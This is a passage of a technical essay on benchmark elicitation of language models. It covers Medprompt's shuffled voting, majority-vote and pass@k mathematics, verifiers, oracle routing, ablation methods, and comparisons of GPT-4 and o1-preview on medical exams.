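| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | latanoprost | timolol | apraclonidine | epinephrine | B | timolol |
| 2 | timolol | epinephrine | latanoprost | apraclonidine | A | timolol |
| 3 | epinephrine | latanoprost | timolol | apraclonidine | A | epinephrine |
| 4 | apraclonidine | latanoprost | epinephrine | timolol | D | timolol |
| 5 | latanoprost | apraclonidine | timolol | epinephrine | A | latanoprost |

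The program has to translate each letter back into a drug before counting. Timolol then wins with three votes, while epinephrine and latanoprost get one each. Counting the raw letters would give A three votes, which is meaningless because A stood for a different drug in each of those calls.

Suppose the model identifies timolol as the answer in 40% of calls and picks option A in the rest. If apraclonidine is always option A, it gets 60% of the votes and wins given enough samples. With shuffling, each of the four drugs is option A a quarter of the time, so that 60% splits into 15% for each. Timolol then gets 55% of the votes, and each of the other drugs gets 15%.

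Nori and colleagues also say that shuffling varies the reasoning more than temperature alone does, which should improve the vote. In their tests, the shuffled vote raised the MedQA score by 2.2 points.

### How a vote changes the odds

Take a question with two options and a model that answers it correctly with probability p on each call. With an odd number of calls n, a majority is correct with probability

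P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of correct calls, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n calls. For n = 5 and p = 0.8, the terms for three, four and five correct calls are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94. For p = 0.4, the terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.32. The Marquis de Condorcet published the same result for juries in 1785.

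| Chance that one call is correct | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

So voting helps on questions where p is above one half and hurts where it is below. The formula assumes independent calls, which is reasonable for separate calls with the same prompt, since no call's output is included in another's input.

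Using a benchmark score as p is a mistake, however, because p can differ from question to question. Suppose one model always gets the same 80% of questions right and always gets the other 20% wrong. Its score stays at 80% however many answers are sampled. A second model is right 70% of the time on every question. It scores 70% with one answer and 84% with a majority vote over five, so it overtakes the first. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in an experiment. A ranking based on one answer per question can therefore differ from a ranking based on votes.

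With more than two options, the right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single rival. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove that as the number of calls grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. They call a question "easy" if that answer is right and "difficult" if it is wrong. Here are two four-option questions that the model gets right on 40% of calls:

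| How the model's answers divide | 1 call | 5 calls | 101 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% right, three rivals at 20% each | 40% | 51% | about 99% |
| 40% right, one rival at 50%, two at 5% each | 40% | 40% | about 14% |

(The figures assume that ties are broken at random.) These two cases look the same on a test with one answer per question. Chen and colleagues found an example of the second when they asked GPT-3.5 to check a factual claim. It gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over enough samples would almost always be wrong.

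### Why more votes can lower a benchmark score

A benchmark usually mixes easy and difficult questions. Suppose every question has two options, and a single call is correct with probability p = 0.8 on 60% of the questions and p = 0.4 on the other 40%. One call scores 64% on average, and a majority vote over five calls scores 69%. With unlimited calls, the model gets every easy question right and every difficult one wrong, so the score falls to 60%. The first few votes mostly help because accuracy rises quickly on the easy questions and falls more slowly on the difficult ones, where p is closer to one half.

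Chen and colleagues observed this pattern with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions. As the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, the score rose and then fell. They fitted a curve to the scores at a few call counts, and it predicted the other scores fairly accurately. A tester could use such a curve to choose how many calls to make, as long as they fit it on questions that aren't in the test.

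An average can also hide large changes on individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single answer, voting raised the average score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because voting can lower that chance by at most 15 points on a question the model gets right 15% of the time, but can raise it by 60 points on one where the right answer is the most common at 40%. Bahuguna had registered a prediction that at least a third of the questions would get worse, and it held for both models on the 151 questions set aside to test it.

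An obvious remedy is to take more samples only when the model seems unsure. Bahuguna accepted the leading answer after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed, and took 64 samples otherwise. Qwen scored 36.8% with this method, almost the same as with 64 samples every time, and needed about a third fewer samples. Accuracy didn't improve because agreement was a poor sign of correctness. Even on the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, its leading answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

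The benefit of voting varies widely between tasks and models. *Aviary* (2024) reports gains of about 20 points from voting over AI agents' answers on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, with the largest gains from the first four samples. Its procedure dropped attempts that had failed or ended in "unsure", so part of the gain may come from that filter. On legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) finds almost no benefit with newer models. Voting over three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points on 30 test items. Voting over three differently prompted calls added 0.19 to 1.11 points on those items. On 93 further items, it raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's accuracy by 0.36 points and lowered that of a model called Jev by 1.02.

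One reason for small gains may be that many models are quite consistently right or wrong on each question, so a vote can change little. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Their reliability score is 100% for a model that is always right or always wrong on each question, and 0% for one that is right half the time on every question. The average score was 83.1%, and GPT-5-mini had the highest, 90.2%.

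### Coverage and selection

A model that is right 40% of the time will usually produce at least one right answer in five tries. The probability is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 1 − 0.078 = 0.92

Yet a two-option vote over the same five answers is right only 32% of the time. The first figure measures coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right. To turn coverage into a score, a person or a program has to pick out the right answer.

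Programmers' benchmarks report coverage as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. To estimate it, testers generate N attempts per problem, more than k, and count the number c that are correct. For each problem they compute

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

and then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the N are all wrong. If 4 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to draw five of them, and 6 of those contain no correct attempt, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%. This is higher than 92% because it describes one batch with exactly four correct attempts. Averaged over many batches from a model with p = 0.4, the estimate is 92%.

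*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer on 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the most improved selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. On many problems, the correct answers were too rare for a vote to select them.

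High coverage can also come from lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and covered 57% with 10,000. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, so it probably guessed some of them. To check for this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Brown and colleagues read 105 of its GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%, including on problems it rarely solved. They did not report the same check for Pythia.

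Guessing is a much bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. Five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time, and 21 guesses include it 99.8% of the time. A coverage figure for MedQA would therefore be a very weak measure of medical knowledge.

### Ways to select an answer

Testers can choose among sampled answers in several ways, and these differ mainly in what they require.

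| Selection rule | How it picks | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | most common answer | answers that a program can match and count |
| Refinement | the model reads its drafts and answers again | more calls and a longer prompt |
| Trained verifier | a second model scores each answer | training data for the second model |
| Automatic test | a program runs the code or checks the proof | a task that a program can check |
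| Oracle | looks up the answer key | the answers to the test questions |

Ensemble refinement lets Med-PaLM 2 choose among its own drafts. Singhal and colleagues had the model write 11 drafts with explanations, which a program added to the original prompt. The model read this longer prompt before writing each of 33 revised answers, and a vote among those decided the final answer. A plain vote counts only the answer letters, but a model that sees the explanations can adopt an answer that only two of the 11 drafts gave if their reasoning is better. The method could also work on questions with long written answers, where a program can't simply count matches, though Singhal and colleagues used it only for multiple choice because of its cost.

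| Benchmark | Five examples, one answer | 11 chains of thought, vote | Ensemble refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MMLU anatomy | 77.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |

Refinement scored 1.7 points higher than the vote on MedQA, or about 22 questions, but it used 44 model calls instead of 11. Singhal and colleagues did not report a vote over 44 plain chains of thought, so the extra calls may explain some of the gain.

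The second column adds both chains of thought and a vote, so either could have caused the losses on PubMedQA. When the team later wrote a better prompt for PubMedQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.8% with one answer and 81.8% with a vote over 11 answers. Voting added two points there, so the earlier losses probably came from the chain-of-thought prompt.

A trained verifier is a second model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues cite an early result on GSM8K by Cobbe and colleagues, whose fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 35% alone and 55% with a verifier of the same size. But when right answers are rare, most of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept 9 or 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the accepted answers are right. Taking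 more samples doesn't change that percentage.

Brown and colleagues used a reward model, a verifier trained on human preferences, to select answers on GSM8K and MATH, either by picking the highest-scoring answer or by weighting a vote. Both methods levelled off at around 100 samples, as the plain vote did, while coverage rose above 95%. Their reward model dates from 2024, and newer verifiers may do better.

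Automatic tests can be much more accurate. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so one correct proof among thousands of attempts is enough. For software, Brown and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, which gives a model real bug reports and checks its code edits with the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same agent framework solved 26.7% for $51.

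The 56% is still a coverage figure. An attempt counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's own grading tests, which include tests that developers wrote for the real fix. A programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests and would have to write their own or rely on weaker ones.

Tests can be wrong as well. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. They also checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and found that 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. This was partly because some problems allow several valid outputs but the tests accept only one. Inconsistent tests favour repeated sampling, because each further attempt is another chance to pass by luck. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) presents a planner for dividing computing time when verifiers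 are imperfect, and warns that the planner maximises success as the benchmark defines it, even if that definition is flawed.

### Oracle routing

Different models get different questions right, so a tester can also select among models. A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models. An oracle router is a hypothetical one that knows each model's chance of success on every question and always picks the best. If μ(q, m) is the chance that model m answers question q correctly, and there are N questions, the oracle router scores

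(1/N) × Σ over questions of the highest μ(q, m) among the models

Fowler and colleagues, most of whom work at Martian, which develops model routers, estimated this score in June 2026 for 21 models and 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, and the oracle router scored 88.8%. They report a 54% reduction in errors, which is the average of the 16 separate reductions and so gives a lot of weight to benchmarks where few errors were left. On one set of Python problems, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as a reduction of about 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a command line, the reduction was 13.9%. Calculated from the two average scores, errors fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

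According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. This figure comes from a different set-up, in which every model answers every question ten times and a perfect judge picks a right answer if there is one. The average score is then 95.2%. The abstract describes the comparison as matched on cost, but in the paper's cost table this set-up costs about 55 times as much as the best single model, even with the judge counted as free. The set-up also rewards guessing. On GPQA Diamond it scores 100% when each model answers once, but 21 models guessing at random on four-option questions would score 99.8% with the same judge.

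Even the lower oracle figure is hard to estimate. Suppose two models are each right half the time on a question. No router that chooses before seeing their answers can do better than 50%, but a tester who runs each model once and counts the question as solved if either is right will record 75% on average. The error grows with more models or fewer runs. Fowler and colleagues corrected for it by extrapolating from ten runs to an unlimited number, which lowered the oracle's score on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 53.6% to 49.1%. Their simulations suggest that the simplest form of this extrapolation needs about 50 runs, so they used a more flexible curve and checked it against artificial data. The uncorrected figure can also be unstable. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that, for one pair of models, an oracle based on a single answer from each could score anywhere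 from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which answers the tester happened to keep.

An oracle figure is an upper bound because no router choosing among the same models can do better than one that always knows which will succeed. Nobody could deploy such a router, because that knowledge comes from grading the models' answers against the answer key. Fowler and colleagues write that their frontier "is not a deployment strategy". The figure also doesn't count as a measure of capability, because elicitation isn't allowed to use the answers to the test questions. Even if it did count, it would describe a group of models, not a single one.

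Real routers recover only a small part of the gap between the best single model and an oracle. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists results for one routing benchmark, where the best single model averages 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and an oracle 91.6%. The router therefore gains 3.9 of a possible 23.6 points. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that many of them reach similar accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data and larger models for reading the question helped only modestly. According to *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which summarises those results, the best router trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 points, and several recent routers did not reliably beat the best single model.

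The likely explanation in *The Routing Plateau* is that routers must predict which model will succeed before any model has tried the question. They learn which models are generally strong, but not which one will solve a particular hard problem. The paper suggests letting routers see part of a model's attempt, or its confidence after a first try. That would require extra calls, and Bahuguna's results show that the consistency of a model's answers can be a poor guide to whether they are right.

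## The combined method on medical benchmarks: results, ablation and controls

In the November paper, Nori and colleagues combine Medprompt's three parts into one algorithm. Steps 1 and 2 run once per benchmark, and steps 3 to 5 run for each test question.

1. GPT-4 writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. A program stores the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, with their reasoning and vectors.
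3. The program retrieves the five stored questions nearest to the test question and puts them into the prompt.
4. GPT-4 reasons about the test question and picks an option, five times in total, with a new shuffle of the options each time.
5. The program returns the option that GPT-4 picked most often.

All five calls use the same examples, so the replies differ only because of the shuffling and random sampling. Five votes can split 2–2–1, and the algorithm has no rule for breaking that tie.

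### Results and cost

The November paper compares Medprompt with the researchers' own plain-prompt scores from March and with Med-PaLM 2. These are six of its nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, plain prompt (March) | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 86.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
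| MMLU medical genetics | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 93.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Nori and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they claim that GPT-4 with Medprompt outperforms the other models on every benchmark. It only ties with Med-PaLM 2 on professional medicine, and its lead on PubMedQA is a single question out of 500. MedMCQA is much better evidence of an advantage, because a lead of 6.8 points on the 4,183 questions the team used means about 280 more correct answers.

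The Med-PaLM 2 column gives the best result from several strategies for each dataset. According to a footnote in the paper, every GPT-4 figure comes from one consistent strategy, but that isn't quite true of the plain-prompt column, headed "5 shot". Its PubMedQA figure, 75.2%, is the score Nori and colleagues reported in the March paper for GPT-4 with no examples. With five examples, GPT-4 scored 74.4%. The figures for college biology and college medicine are also the scores without examples. The column therefore seems to contain the better of the two March scores for each benchmark, which makes Medprompt's gain over five-shot prompting look smaller by up to 1.4 points.

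On MedQA, Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 with Medprompt got 9.8% wrong. The paper's headline figure of a 27% reduction in errors comes from

(13.5 − 9.8) / 13.5 = 0.27

Medprompt also uses fewer calls than Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement, five per test question against 44. But the five don't include the preparation, in which GPT-4 reasons about each of MedQA's 10,178 training questions at least once. That adds about eight calls for each of the 1,273 test questions, bringing the total to about 13 per question. A tester runs the preparation only once, so it would add fewer calls per question on a longer test.

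Calls also differ in length, so the number of calls doesn't show the full cost. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a post from November 2024, charts the cost of running the whole MedQA test on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. It is roughly $5 with no examples, $50 with examples and $200 with Medprompt. Five Medprompt calls cost about 40 times as much as one bare call because each includes five worked examples and produces written reasoning. Whether 90.2% counts towards GPT-4's capability depends on whether the budget covers that extra cost.

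### Sampling error on MedQA

A different set of 1,273 exam questions would have given a somewhat different score. If p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Medprompt, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.902 × 0.098 / 1,273) = 0.016, or 1.6 points either way. The margin for a difference between two systems is wider because both scores are uncertain. For Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2, it is about 2.5 points if the two results are treated as independent, so Medprompt's lead of 3.7 points is probably real.

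Nori and colleagues also ran a larger version of Medprompt with 20 examples and 11 votes. It scored 90.6%, which they describe as a new state of the art. That is about 1,153 correct answers, compared with 1,148 for the smaller version.

Both versions answered the same questions, so the comparison depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the larger version was right on 25 of these and the smaller on 20. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 45 questions would be like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the difference would be √45, or about 6.7 questions, which is more than the lead of five. Even if there were only five such questions and the larger version got all of them right, two equally good versions would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in 16.

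So the rise to 90.6% doesn't show whether more examples and votes help. They do require more computation, since GPT-4 processes 220 worked examples per test question in the larger version (20 in each of 11 calls), compared with 25 in the standard one.

### What each part added

To find out where the gain came from, Nori and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system one at a time. They started with a bare question and added parts until they had the full method. In the text of the paper, they attribute 3.4 points to chain of thought, 2.2 to few-shot examples and 2.2 to the shuffled vote.

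Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, a post announcing the paper, gives the scores from the paper's diagram of the method:

| Set-up | MedQA | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Five random examples with reasoning | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Five retrieved examples with reasoning | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| The same, with a shuffled vote over five calls | 90.2% | +1.8 |

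The diagram and the text agree except on the vote, which added 1.8 points in the diagram and 2.2 in the text. The text's figure may come from the larger version, since the increase from 88.4% to 90.6% is 2.2 points, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The text gives no separate figure for retrieval.

Retrieval added the least, about 14 more correct answers, which is hard to distinguish from chance. This suggests that the retrieved examples mostly bring out what GPT-4 already knows. With random examples and written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 87.3% in a single call, slightly above Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. With the same five examples for every question and reasoning it wrote itself, it scored 86.9%, so a tester with five labelled questions could roughly match the medically trained model. Facts from similar training questions may have helped a little, but they can't account for most of the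 gain.

### Why the order matters

The gain from each part depends on which parts are already there. Take an invented case with two parts, reasoning and voting:

| Parts in use | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 80% |
| Reasoning only | 82% |
| Voting only | 81% |
| Both | 87% |

Reasoning and voting together add 7 points, and there are two correct ways to divide that gain, depending on which the tester adds first. If reasoning comes first, it adds 2 points and voting adds 5. If voting comes first, it adds 1 point and reasoning adds 6.

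Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order. For a part i,

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of (score just after adding i − score just before)

In the invented case, reasoning gets (2 + 6)/2 = 4 points and voting gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values would be the sounder method. They instead ordered the techniques by complexity, and they ask readers to treat the ablation figures as approximate.

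The Medprompt paper left Shapley values to future work because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parts. The number is still manageable for Medprompt, which has 12 possible combinations: no examples, random examples or retrieved ones, with or without reasoning, and with or without a vote. The diagram covers five of them. Running all 12 on MedQA would take 36 calls per question, or about 46,000 calls, plus the preparation. Shapley values would still have the same sampling error, though, and they wouldn't directly show which part to drop to save money. A tester could find that by removing one part at a time from the full method.

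Step-by-step reasoning and examples may interact. Reasoning without examples brought no benefit when Nori and colleagues tried it in March, while adding reasoning to the examples raised the score by 3.4 points in November. But the March test had only 376 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

The ablation also applies only to GPT-4. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, tested Medprompt's main parts on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model scored highest, 64.03%, when it reasoned step by step with no examples, and adding examples consistently lowered its accuracy.

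### Which GPT-4 was it?

The two plain-prompt scores in the diagram are higher than the March scores, by 2.8 points with no examples and 2.5 points with five random examples, even though Nori and colleagues describe the plain-prompt baselines in their ablation as results from the March study.

A newer model would explain this. The November paper calls the model "GPT-4" and gives no version. A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, wrote that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, had powered the original Medprompt. The evidence in the two papers is as follows:

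| Where | Model behind the 81.4% | Model behind the 90.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 paper, results table | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| 2024 paper, headings of the results table | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 2024 paper, footnotes to that table | first release of GPT-4 | no version, only a reference to the November 2023 paper |
| 2024 paper, section on cost | not mentioned | GPT-4 Turbo |

The footnote must be right about the 81.4% and the heading wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo didn't exist in March 2023. But the footnote can't apply to the whole column, because the column includes a score on a Japanese medical exam from February 2024. For the 90.2%, the heading and the section on cost both name GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, a post from December 2023, also reports using GPT-4-1106, OpenAI's label for GPT-4 Turbo, for Medprompt runs on another benchmark.

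The headline comparison, 81.4% to 90.2%, therefore probably changes the model as well as the prompt. The diagram makes it possible to split the 8.8 points:

| Change | Points on MedQA |
| --- | --- |
| From five random examples in March to five random examples in November | 2.5 |
| Reasoning in the examples | 3.4 |
| Retrieval | 1.1 |
| Shuffled vote | 1.8 |
| Total | 8.8 |

The 2.5 points are probably due to the newer model, though they could also come from a different prompt template or from drawing the examples from a different set of questions. None of these is an effect of Medprompt. The other 6.3 points are a better estimate of the elicitation gap that a plain five-example prompt leaves, assuming the team used the same model for every stage of the diagram. By this measure, Medprompt cut GPT-4's error rate from 16.1% to 9.8%, a reduction of 39%. Measured from the March baseline, the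 reduction would be 47%.

Settling the matter would require testing both versions of GPT-4 with both prompts. Three of those four results probably exist already, and the missing one is the first GPT-4 with Medprompt.

The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 better supports its claim, which is that a general model can beat a medically tuned one without medical tuning. GPT-4 Turbo is a general model too. But GPT-4 Turbo came out about six months after Med-PaLM 2's results, so some of its lead may come from general progress in language models.

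### The held-out check

Prompt design can also inflate a score. A researcher who tries many prompts on the same questions and keeps the best one may end up with a prompt that suits those questions but does worse on others, a problem called overfitting. To test for it, Nori and colleagues randomly set aside 20% of each benchmark and didn't look at those questions until they had finished designing the method. They write that they had seen no evidence of a similar precaution in earlier studies.

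Averaged over the nine benchmarks, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.6% on the questions used during design and 91.3% on the held-out ones. It scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine benchmarks. This is reassuring, because overfitting would tend to make the held-out scores lower.

However, the check is fairly coarse. The held-out part of medical genetics has only 20 questions, so each one is worth five points, and the average gives that benchmark as much weight as MedMCQA, which has about 800. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about 2.6 points. The held-out score could easily have come out 0.7 points higher by chance, and a fair coin tossed nine times would land heads at least six times in a quarter of attempts. So the check makes it very unlikely that overfitting explains the whole gain, but it could have missed an inflation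 of a point or two. It also can't show whether the questions were in GPT-4's training data, because the seen and held-out questions come from the same datasets.

### Other fields

Medprompt helped about as much on eight other sets of exam questions as on the medical benchmarks, which suggests that it was not tailored to medical exams. Nori and colleagues ran the finished method on six sets from MMLU, covering electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and on two sets of questions in the style of the US licensing exam for nurses. Medprompt raised the average score on these eight sets by 7.3 points over a prompt with no examples. The paper reports an equivalent gain of 7.1 points on the nine medical benchmarks.

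The reported 7.1-point gain is hard to reproduce. Medprompt's nine medical scores average 90.8%, which is 7.9 points above the 82.9% average of the nine March scores without examples. The gain is 7.1 points only against the column headed "5 shot", which averages 83.7%. The team may have used that column by mistake or rerun the prompt without examples on the newer model. The conclusion is the same either way, since 7.3 is close to both 7.1 and 7.9.

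The gain on a broader test was smaller. In December 2023, Microsoft published results for all 57 subjects of MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a five-example prompt and 89.1% with Medprompt, a gain of 2.7 points. The gain was smaller partly because this baseline already had examples and started from a higher score. But Medprompt also removed a smaller share of errors, about a fifth, compared with 43% on the medical benchmarks against the "5 shot" column. Medprompt evidently works outside medicine, but the eight sets in the November paper may have suited it better than most subjects do.

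Raising the number of calls from five to 20 brought the MMLU score to 89.56%. The researchers then added answers from a simpler prompt and used GPT-4's confidence in each candidate to help choose between them. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%, which suggests that the elaborate prompt isn't best for every question.

All of these exams are multiple choice, so a program can count the votes. For written answers, Nori and colleagues suggest either taking the answer whose vector is closest to all the others or showing GPT-4 the full set and asking it to pick the most likely one, but they didn't test either idea.

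## What works on reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, ten months after the Medprompt paper. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on the medical benchmarks they had used for GPT-4 and published the results in November 2024 in *From Medprompt to o1*. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. GPT-4 had scored 90.2% with Medprompt, which used examples and a vote, so o1-preview got about 74 more questions right.

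| Benchmark | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| MMLU college medicine | 85.6% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 97.4% | 95.2% | 97.0% |

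Medprompt kept its lead only on clinical knowledge, by about six questions. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but with a plain prompt it matched Medprompt's score on the Japanese exam and beat it on professional medicine. So a newer model provided, a year later, some of the improvement that elaborate prompting had added in 2023.

The Japanese exam was a check on memorization because candidates sat it in February 2024, after o1-preview's training data ended. The researchers removed questions with images or several right answers, which left 275 untranslated questions with five options each. o1-preview missed five of them, and the pass mark is usually around 80%. Its lead over the other models was larger on long questions, which usually describe a patient, than on short ones.

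On the self-assessment for Step 3 of the US medical licensing exam, o1-preview did no better than the original GPT-4. It scored 80.7%, compared with 81.3% for the original GPT-4 and 80.6% for GPT-4o. Some of the self-assessment questions are missing their pictures, which may limit how high a model can score.

### Which parts of Medprompt still helped

Nori and colleagues then tested Medprompt's components on o1-preview one at a time. OpenAI had fixed the model's temperature at 1.0, so its answers varied between runs. The team ran each condition three times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

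Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered the MedQA score. Their effect on the other benchmarks was mixed, and negative on average. An instruction that described the exam and told the model to think deeply helped slightly. A majority vote over several runs, with the answer options shuffled each time, raised the score on every benchmark.

The researchers suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, and they cite OpenAI's guide, which warns that too much retrieved context can hurt performance. The prompt template points to another possible cause. It introduces the examples as questions "with answers" and ends with an opening bracket for the letter, so the examples apparently contained no reasoning, unlike Medprompt's. After five questions with immediate answers, a model might reason less about the sixth. The result is decent evidence against using examples without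 reasoning on one early reasoning model, but much weaker evidence against examples in general.

The team also varied how long o1-preview reasoned by changing only the wording of the prompt. In one version, the user claims to be in an emergency and wants an answer as fast as possible. In the other, the user is in no rush and adds, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." Both versions ask for the answer alone, so any extra reasoning happens in hidden "reasoning tokens", which OpenAI counts and bills but doesn't show. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise.

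This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that longer reasoning helps, because the model is the same in both conditions. But the emergency prompt also says that speed matters more than careful analysis, which could lower accuracy for reasons other than shorter reasoning. Developers have since added a reasoning-effort setting to many models, so testers can now change the amount of reasoning without changing the question.

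### What the extra accuracy costs

The o1 paper prices a run through all 1,273 MedQA questions at the rates of October 2024. Three of the set-ups lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, where no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate:

| Set-up | MedQA | Cost of the whole test | Cost of each additional right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with examples | about 88% | about $5 | |
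| GPT-4o with Medprompt | about 92% | about $50 | about $0.90 |
| o1-preview, vote over five runs | about 96% | about $500 | about $9 |

Each gain of four points requires a set-up that costs ten times as much as the one before it. The last gain may cost less than that, because the paper's main results already give 96.0% for o1-preview with a single plain prompt, and one run costs about $100 if five cost $500. The paper also reports that voting improved on the plain prompt, so the vote's 96% may be rounded down.

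o1-preview was also both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, so someone who only wanted correct answers had no reason to keep using the older combination. An evaluator is in a different position. To find out what GPT-4 Turbo can do, the evaluator has to elicit GPT-4 Turbo, however good its successor is.

### Why asking for reasoning stopped helping

Medprompt's examples led GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. o1-preview does this without being asked. Asking it to reason step by step changes little, and OpenAI advises against it.

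The method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022 illustrates how training can build a prompting technique into a model. It filters the model's reasoning much as Medprompt does, but developers then fine-tune the model on the reasoning that passes the filter instead of putting it into a prompt, which makes the effect permanent. OpenAI has described o1's training only in outline, so it's unclear how closely it resembles this method.

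*To CoT or Not to CoT*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that prompted reasoning had large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, models scored almost the same with and without a chain of thought unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Medical questions rarely contain one, so o1-preview's jump on medical exams is somewhat surprising. Perhaps trained reasoning is better than prompted reasoning, or perhaps o1-preview has more medical knowledge than GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these explanations, because that would take a copy of o1-preview without the reasoning training.

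Besides the prompt, testers of reasoning models can change how long the model reasons, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. On long tasks, they can also change how much of its earlier work the model still sees.

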